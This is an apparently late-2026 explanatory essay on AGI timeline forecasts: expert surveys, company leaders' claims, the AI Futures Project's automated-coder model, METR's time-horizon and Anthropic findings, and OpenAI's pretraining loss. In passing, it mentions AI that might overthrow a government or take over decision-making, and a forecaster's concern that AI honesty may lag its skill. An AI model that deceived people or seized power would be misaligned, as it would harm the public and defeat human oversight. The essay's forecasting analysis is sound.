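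Driving falls somewhere in between. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used it as their main evidence that such learning is slow, pointing out that Waymo had spent 14 years without matching human drivers. By 2025 Waymo was running taxis in five major American cities and planning to double that number in 2026. Brooks reports that it now has permission to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. However, the cars still depend on remote staff, and in May 2026 Waymo took them off freeways after several safety incidents. Waymo's progress has weakened Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument about driving but has not refuted it.

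Robot hardware remains an obstacle. Sanders noted that many people around the world would operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, but that hardly anyone hires them to, which suggests that robot bodies are inadequate even when a human controls them. Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036.

Money looks like less of a problem than it did. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that a company could raise $100 billion or more for a speculative project, but by March 2025 investment was in the hundreds of billions (Fortune, 2025). However, chip factories still take three to five years to build.

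Regulation might or might not delay artificial general intelligence. In the Cybernews poll, 39.2% of researchers wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

The remaining risks have had little time to occur. If a 30% risk of a derailing war is spread evenly over the nineteen and a half years from the paper to its deadline, the risk in the first three and a half years is only about 6%. Getting through those years without one raises the chance of avoiding such a war by the deadline from 70% to about 75%.

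Even on the generous assumption that the first three steps are now certain, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to only 10%. But two of those seven, robots and mass production, are included because the contest's question covered physical work at an enormous scale. LEAP's definition of AGI requires neither, and without them the figure is 38%. The paper is therefore a much better argument against the rapid replacement of all human labour than against AI that can do most office work.

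The paper is also weaker evidence for a wait of forty years than its title might suggest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100, and a forecaster could accept all their numbers and still choose 2050, 2070 or 2090.

### What happened with self-driving cars

Sceptics also point out that people have announced human-level AI before. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 forecasts of self-driving cars from 1940 to 2023, a related case with clearer results. By their count, 27 had proved too optimistic, and it was too early to judge the other four. The forecasts are not all independent, since eight came from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and many of the rest came from companies with cars to sell. But the list also includes forecasts by a quarter of the AI experts in a 1973 survey and by a Stanford University committee in 2016.

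Brooks sees the same pattern in AI. He thought the excitement in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step towards AGI was much like the excitement about self-driving cars in 2018, when he made his predictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024).

This is a good reason to distrust a confident early date, especially from someone who is raising money, but it is a poor way to choose a late one. Any invention that takes decades will collect failed predictions until it arrives, so a long list of them doesn't show that the invention is still far off.

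Self-driving cars at least suggest how long the gap between a demonstration and a product can be. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and 38 years later Waymo was running its taxi service in five cities. If today's AI is about as far from AGI as that car was from a working taxi, AGI would arrive in 2064, very close to the old estimate. But Brooks also rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012, 13 years before the five-city service. If today's AI is more like that car, AGI would arrive in 2039.

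## The case that it is less than ten years away

Ten years from December 2026 is the end of 2036, earlier than the median in any of the large expert surveys. The heads of the leading AI companies have expected AGI before then for some time. During 2026 several outside forecasters moved towards their view, mostly because AI had begun to do a noticeable share of building better AI.

### What company leaders say

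In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, seems to have grown more cautious by December 2025, when he said AGI could be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. But by May 2026 he was talking about 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he gave 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide.

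Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive even earlier, by early 2027, which is now at most a few months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%, using its own definition of powerful AI.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has been more specific about one step towards AGI, an automated AI researcher. He was talking about one in October 2025, as Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports. OpenAI's target for building it was March 2028, though a target is a weaker commitment than a forecast. Some employees of AI companies seem to think along similar lines. A letter they signed in July 2026, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Clark, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

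All these people work for companies that gain when investors believe AGI is near, and Anthropic went public in November 2026, as the newsletter writer Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Hassabis has also admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

These are good reasons to look for evidence elsewhere, but they don't make the dates wrong. Google had much the same interest in an early date in December 2025, when Hassabis said five to ten years, so that interest can't easily explain why he has since more than halved his estimate. It also fits badly with the behaviour of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, proposes legislation for his own industry, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. (A cynic could reply that regulation often protects the market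 leaders.)

### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on a podcast and does not sell AI models. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now thinks that by 2030 it will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

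Patel still thinks today's models lack some abilities. For a year and a half he had argued that their inability to learn on the job makes them less productive, and he held that view eleven days after the essay. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he called it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he has changed his estimate of how long the missing abilities will take to arrive, because he now expects AI to do much of the research.

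AI's discoveries in mathematics persuaded Patel. It had made them through great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from different fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new areas of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is only part of that. An AI company mainly wants a training method that gives better results, and it can test by experiment whether it has one.

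His example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Many researchers already knew its central component, attention, which lets a network pass information across long stretches of text. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have combined the necessary ideas two years earlier. If many such combinations remain undiscovered, a tireless system that has read every paper should find them quickly.

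This bears directly on Brooks's estimate of ten to twenty years for a new research idea. Patel's argument is convincing for discoveries like the transformer, but much less so for ideas as new as the artificial neuron once was, because in mathematics AI has been weakest at that kind of originality.

Patel also cites figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 10% of OpenAI researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figures measure how much researchers use AI rather than how much it helps them. Anthropic's figure comes closer to measuring the benefit, but it depends on what the company counts as leading.

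### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Patel's argument includes no method for calculating a date. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to provide one. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and does not sell AI, though his reputation depends partly on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in that year. His median estimate for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He has since moved it earlier.

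The group's model starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would choose over its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the August 2026 version, which projects "effective compute", the computing power used to train the best model, adjusted for better software. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The model also depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. That amount is unknown, so the group estimates it in three ways.

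Kokotajlo and colleagues begin with the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a stated success rate. They extend the trend until the tasks are long enough for an Automated Coder, but nobody knows how long that is. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo cut his own estimate of the required length from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which can change the predicted date enormously.

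Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The model uses its authors' estimates of the current uplift and its growth rate to calculate when AI could do all the coding alone.

For the revenue method, they compare the leading AI company's annual revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI ability. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They extend this curve and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. They expect growth to slow, so they use a current rate of five to seven times a year instead of ten. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue across the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and that growth reached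 an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells to customers instead of keeping for research.

Each author chooses how much weight to give the three methods, and the model mixes the results accordingly. For example, an author might give uplift half the weight and the other two methods a quarter each. If the chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 is 60% under uplift and 50% and 30% under the other two, the mixture gives 50%. Uplift gets the most weight in the actual forecasts. The AI Futures Project argues that the uplift an Automated Coder needs is clearer than the time horizon or revenue it needs, and that uplift grows more steadily than the time horizon does.

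The three methods gave very similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the authors admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards numbers that fit their existing views, and Eli Lifland looked at the output of a simpler uplift model before setting his inputs. The three methods also share the same projection of effective compute, so if it rises too fast, all three dates will be too early even though they agree.

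### From twice as fast to twenty times as fast

The simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made engineers 2 times as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times, and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. The 1 comes off because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. What has to grow is the excess, from 1 to 19:

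log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

That gives May 2028. Here is what happens with less favourable numbers.

| Inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| Uplift is now only 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
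| All three changes together | 96 months | August 2034 |

The figure of 32 is the full model's median, and 1.04 is about the lowest current uplift that Kokotajlo considers plausible. The 1.04 comes from an experiment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these results were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

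The original path would take 45 years only if the excess doubled once every ten and a half years. On a path starting from 1.04, the excess would have to double about every five years, which is still twelve times slower than Kokotajlo's estimate. Small changes to the inputs therefore cannot produce the forty-to-fifty-year forecast. Someone who holds that forecast has to reject the extrapolation or believe that AGI will come long after AI has automated coding.

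The extrapolation could fail. If uplift levels off at 5 because the rest of an engineer's job is deciding what to build and finding out what colleagues want, the doublings stop and the forecast milestone is never reached. The full model includes levelling off, since the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. But it puts the top of the curve above 100%, so AI can always do all the tasks eventually. The reason given is that it is unrealistic to expect humans to stay better at some important coding tasks for ever. That is probably right, but full automation could still take a very long time.

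In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of tasks AI could reliably do on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than influential forecasts implied.

The five-month doubling time rests mainly on self-reports by Anthropic's staff. They reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 by April 2026. The excess over 1 had grown twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. This doubling time was lengthened to three and a half months because the second survey was about an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then raised it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

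The authors think employees probably overestimate their uplift. If people always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. But if they exaggerated more in the second survey, uplift is growing more slowly than it seems. The two surveys are also not really comparable, because the first figure is a median for the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and had found in earlier research that people answer similar questions inaccurately.

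Long-range sceptics might have a stronger case if they accepted the coding forecast but denied that AGI would soon follow. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, doing it 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.9 times faster. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a similar idea to explain why a large increase in code at Anthropic need not mean an equal increase in research. Someone who agrees with Brooks about the missing discoveries could consistently expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI in 2070.

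### What comes after the Automated Coder

An Automated Coder may still be poor at choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill called research taste, so the model projects taste separately. When AI is good enough at both coding and research taste, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would rather have this system and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. From then on, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the next milestone is TED-AI, which matches top experts at nearly everything. An August update to the model added a delay to this loop, because a better training method helps only after the company has trained a new model with it. The delay made the fastest sequences less likely.

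In his August forecast Kokotajlo gave even odds of an Automated Coder by November 2027 and of a Superhuman AI Researcher by about the end of 2028. Brendan Halstead adjusted the gap between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. In a quarter of the simulated futures he made it last at least six months, to allow for unforeseen obstacles. In three-quarters of them he capped it at two, five or ten years, because AI should by then also be speeding up chip design and production.

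For the Automated Coder itself, the authors' forecasts in August were these:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland expected automated coding in about three years but, as the last column shows, gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. That date is in the middle of the old estimate's range for AGI itself.

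All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The authors had not made this clear before, and some had assumed it while their published material suggested otherwise. A government ban or an agreement between companies to slow down would delay the real dates. Halstead, for example, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. If there were also a one-in-four chance that somebody stopped development first, his figure would fall to 45% and his median would move from 2029 to some time after January 2030.

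Lifland and Halstead also adjusted their forecasts for flaws in the model. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered errors, partly because a similar adjustment had worked before. When an earlier version predicted a slightly more demanding coding milestone for December 2028, he had said 2030, and by August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He also worried that the model assumes data improve in step with algorithms, when good data may be harder to produce, especially where artificial data are a poor substitute for real examples. Halstead thought that AI's reliability and honesty might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit its usefulness. He lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because it seemed too confident.

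### The November revision

These forecasts lasted less than three months. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined test score since October 2025, up from about 15. That is about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

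Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI must be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and in these the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a much smaller speedup in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

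All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030.

METR's report was the biggest reason for this change, and outsiders cannot check its most important parts. Anthropic removed key evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also needs the company's cooperation to get access. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speedup could have been as small as 1.1 times, and 80% of the extra speed would then be hardly noticeable.

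The new forecast also has a problem that more access would not solve. When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the world may be moving faster than expected, or the model may be wrong. Keeping only the few simulated futures that match what happened does not fix a wrong model. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

Other people who expect very fast progress are less certain about 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50% and worries that some forecasters are overreacting. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

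The researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is slightly more than ten years away but 26 years before the earliest date in the old range.

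## How much of the disagreement comes from the question asked

Kokotajlo and Erdil argued about the same event, but many other forecasts differ partly because people answered different questions. The AI Impacts surveys show how much that matters. Respondents get different versions of a question at random, so the groups should hold much the same views on average. If their answers differ a lot, the cause must be the question or whatever came just before it. AI Impacts explains that its team noticed in the early rounds that apparently trivial changes in wording affected the answers, so it has kept asking every version since.

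### Every task, but not every job

The median dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour have always been at least 56 years apart. The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and the December 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
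| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These dates make little sense together. If a machine can read scans, plan operations, cut, and explain the risks to a patient better than a surgeon, it can also do the surgeon's job. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation. On that reading, HLMI could not arrive before full automation, let alone 56 years before it. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people and then go largely unused for several generations, while also doing the AI research during two of them.

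Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and that the question about full automation follows a series of questions about particular jobs. Respondents may also see less connection between tasks and occupations than the team does.

A former AI Impacts employee examined these ideas and several others in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, written while the December 2024 round was under way. The missing sentence about disruption is an unlikely cause, because respondents would have had to notice the omission and expect a disaster that sets AI back by decades, which even COVID did not do. Perhaps "full automation of labour" made people think of machines actually replacing workers, although the survey told them to consider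 only feasibility. Or they may have taken "tasks" to mean mental work and "occupations" to include physical work, but then they must expect robotics to need at least another fifty years after AI has mastered all mental work, even with that AI's help.

A reader of the essay suggested that some respondents were avoiding the uncomfortable thought that automating everything would include automating the decisions of managers and politicians, which would amount to an AI takeover. But "every task" includes those decisions too, so this avoidance should make their HLMI forecasts later by just as much.

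A better explanation is that the two groups first considered examples of different difficulty. Before the HLMI question, one group estimated dates for four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and assembling LEGO. Respondents expected AI to manage most of the listed tasks within ten years. Before the question about full automation, the other group estimated dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. The dates for surgeon and AI researcher were later than those for any of the 39 tasks.

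The essay takes a similar view, that the gap is related to what people imagine a task to be. It also proposes a test that needs no new survey. Different respondents saw different tasks, so if the examples matter, people who happened to get hard ones should have given later dates for HLMI.

If many respondents were thinking of small, well-defined tasks, 2042 is too early to be their date for AGI, because a machine could do all such tasks and still be unable to do an AI researcher's job. But 2098 is not a reliable replacement. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for only 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 their median answer for 50 years was 10%, so the date at which they would reach 50% depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to their answers. The combined date also moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by autumn 2023.

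### Naming a year or naming a probability

The wording of the HLMI question also affects the answers. Half of the respondents are asked to name years, and the other half are asked to name probabilities. In 2023, respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who named probabilities gave it the same chance by 2057.

This difference also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski sets out, so curve-fitting did not create it. Among respondents who named a year, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away. Those who named a probability gave a median of only 30% at 20 years, and the median did not reach 50% until 40 years.

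The form of the question had the same effect on forecasts for retail salespeople. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace them by 2043 when the survey supplied that year. But when the survey asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

None of this explains why the two forms differ. One possible reason is that naming a year for a 90% chance means accepting that the chance will get that high. Someone who doubts HLMI will ever arrive can express that doubt more easily by giving each date a low probability. People who are unsure may also prefer middling numbers, which would give late dates in one form and early dates in the other.

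Neither form of the question is obviously better, so AI Impacts combines the answers to both, which gives the published date of 2047, between 2040 from one form and 2057 from the other. The trend is more trustworthy than the date because each round of the survey has used both forms. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate from 2022.

### From 2047 to 2073 without a new survey

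Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers, changing the method one step at a time. Some of the original gamma curves fitted the answers badly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski first replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

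The choice between the mean and the median of the curves makes more difference. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. For 2080 they say 10%, 95% and 99%, so the mean is 68% and the median is 95%. The median starts lower and ends higher, so it makes the group look more certain about the timing than the mean does.

With the mean, a minority of extreme sceptics can keep the curve low for a very long time. The mean curve for full automation of labour does not reach 80% until 2843. Choosing the mean or the median matters much less in the middle of the curve, and makes little difference to the 50% date for either HLMI or full automation. Adamczewski uses the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement on the mean.

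Treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question changes the headline estimate the most. Adamczewski gave the two sets of answers equal weight and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This median is 26 years later than the usual HLMI figure. It falls between 2066 and 2076, the range implied by "forty to fifty years", so someone can defend that estimate from the 2023 survey by pooling the questions.

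Adamczewski pools the forecasts because readers otherwise choose the date they like, which is nearly always the earlier one. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both that and the date for full automation.

The complaint is fair, but quoting both dates would also solve the problem. The laundry and surgeon examples suggest that the two groups were imagining different events, and if so, 2073 is not a forecast of either event.

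### What LEAP's 2050 assumes

LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Without that assumption, the chance of such agreement reaches 50% around 2057. That later date depends on the typical expert's estimate of an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100.

An expert who gave it a 95% chance and kept the same conditional dates would reach even odds when the conditional chance reached about 53% (0.50 ÷ 0.95). On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, that happens in about 2052. An expert who gave it 60% would not reach even odds until after 2065, and one who gave it less than 50% would not reach them this century.

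It is also possible that no expert gave both 80% and 2050. For example, three experts might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving and, assuming it does, expect it in 2040, 2070 and 2050 respectively. The medians would be 80% and 2050, but none of the three would have given both answers.

The institute asks about agreement among panellists because AGI has no accepted test. A vote gives the question a definite answer, so the organisers can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. But panellists then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

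An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average expert's figure for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's summary reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel.

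Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first is sure that "rapid" will not win a majority, while the second gives it a 23% chance of winning one. The corrected report gives the result as the share of panellists who would choose the rapid scenario.

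The 2026 question about AGI avoids this fault because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The 80% is therefore a probability, though still one about the panel's opinion.

### The researchers who say AGI already exists

In the Cybernews poll, 23 of the 103 respondents (22.3%) said that AGI already exists. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, even if the respondents were a random selection of AI researchers.

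The poll also set a low bar for AGI, defining it as able to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks rather than every task. By that standard, "already here" is a reasonable answer in late 2026, even for someone who expects HLMI to take decades.

According to Playtech, the same poll also asked about superintelligence, a much higher bar, defined as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9% said that this already existed, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years.

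A further 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five. With the 22.3% included, the middle respondent falls in the three-to-five-year group, or roughly between late 2029 and late 2031. That is more than ten years before the latest AI Impacts survey's date for HLMI. Its respondents were different people and answered almost two years earlier, but the easier definition probably explains a good part of the difference.

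### People who answer the same question still differ by decades

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey disagreed widely even when they answered the same question. Some of them read the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the same month and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%. The median answer was 20 years, but 15% said seven years or less (2030 or earlier) and another 15% said 50 years or more (2073 or later). The respondents who were asked for probabilities instead differed just as much. For HLMI within 20 years, 15% gave a chance of 4% or less and another 15% gave 75% or more.

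Readers can interpret even the same words differently. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some homes. One critic thought this was AGI or very close to it. According to one of the LEAP report's authors, others thought in 2025 that the scenario had already happened.

But careful definitions would not remove most of the disagreement, because people also differ about how fast AI is improving. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared US adults with staff at Anthropic. They found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. (This second comparison is less clean,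 because the two groups do different jobs.)

The two groups disagreed much more about what AI would be able to do than about what would follow from it. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in fast progress, but they also report larger time savings from current AI. Of the staff, 59% said AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

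## Whether measured progress leads to general intelligence

Staff surveys are a weak guide to how fast AI is improving, because people misjudge how much time it saves them. Several organisations measure the improvement more directly, and most of their measures show rapid gains. Forecasters disagree about whether continued gains will eventually produce a machine that can do everything people can do, or only the kinds of work being measured.

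### Tasks that take people sixteen hours

The best-known chart shows time horizons and comes from METR, the group that investigated Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 staff and is funded mainly by philanthropic grants, though AI companies give it free computing credits.

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then runs an AI model on the same tasks. The model usually succeeds less often on longer tasks. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*. A sixteen-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

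Most of these figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from episode 47 of AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, and the last figure comes from Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
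| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos | May 2026 | 16 hours |

METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months. The online post *METR Time Horizons* reports that in early 2026 METR found the horizons of recent models were doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

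A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from sixteen hours. AI would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028 at the faster pace and in mid-2030 at the slower one. Even the slower pace doesn't lead to a date like 2066, so anyone who expects AGI that late has to argue that the trend will break or that it measures the wrong thing.

The latest data points are also very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and at 5 hours the model would barely have beaten Opus 4.5. The test works only if a model fails some tasks, but Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. By May, Mythos could solve nearly all of them at the 50% level.

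Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, because AI lacks reliability most of all. If the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, a model with a sixteen-hour horizon at 50% would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. Requiring higher reliability still delays the forecast surprisingly little. If the curve keeps its shape and every horizon doubles every three and a half months, the model's successors will reach 80% on sixteen-hour tasks after seven months and 99% after about two years.

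Witkin makes a more serious complaint, that METR's tasks are unlike real work. A computer can score all of them automatically, none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few. The human completion times also come from a small and unrepresentative group. Progress on messier work might be much slower, and Naam argues that it is. He cites data from inside Google and OpenAI, and finds that the gap between real work and the forecasts is growing.

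Results on year-long tasks with messy goals would be better evidence of whether this progress leads to general intelligence than another point on the present chart. If the length of such tasks that AI could complete also doubled every few months, an arrival date in the 2060s would be very hard to defend.

### Why OpenAI's models started improving faster

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and only later teach it to hold conversations or solve problems. They call the first stage pretraining and measure it by the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what comes next. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data.

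GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these losses are in natural logarithms, the usual unit, the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

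OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to AI speeding up its own development. AI has, however, contributed to the design of the newest models.

On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, it released a model that its president described as the product of two years of research. Fixing the pretraining problem and using the chips that had piled up in the meantime could explain the jump without any help from AI.

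Toby Ord worries that the bend may come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But that change came long before the bend in 2026, so it is unlikely to be the cause.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model tries tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan's comparison appears in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The capability scores come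 from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
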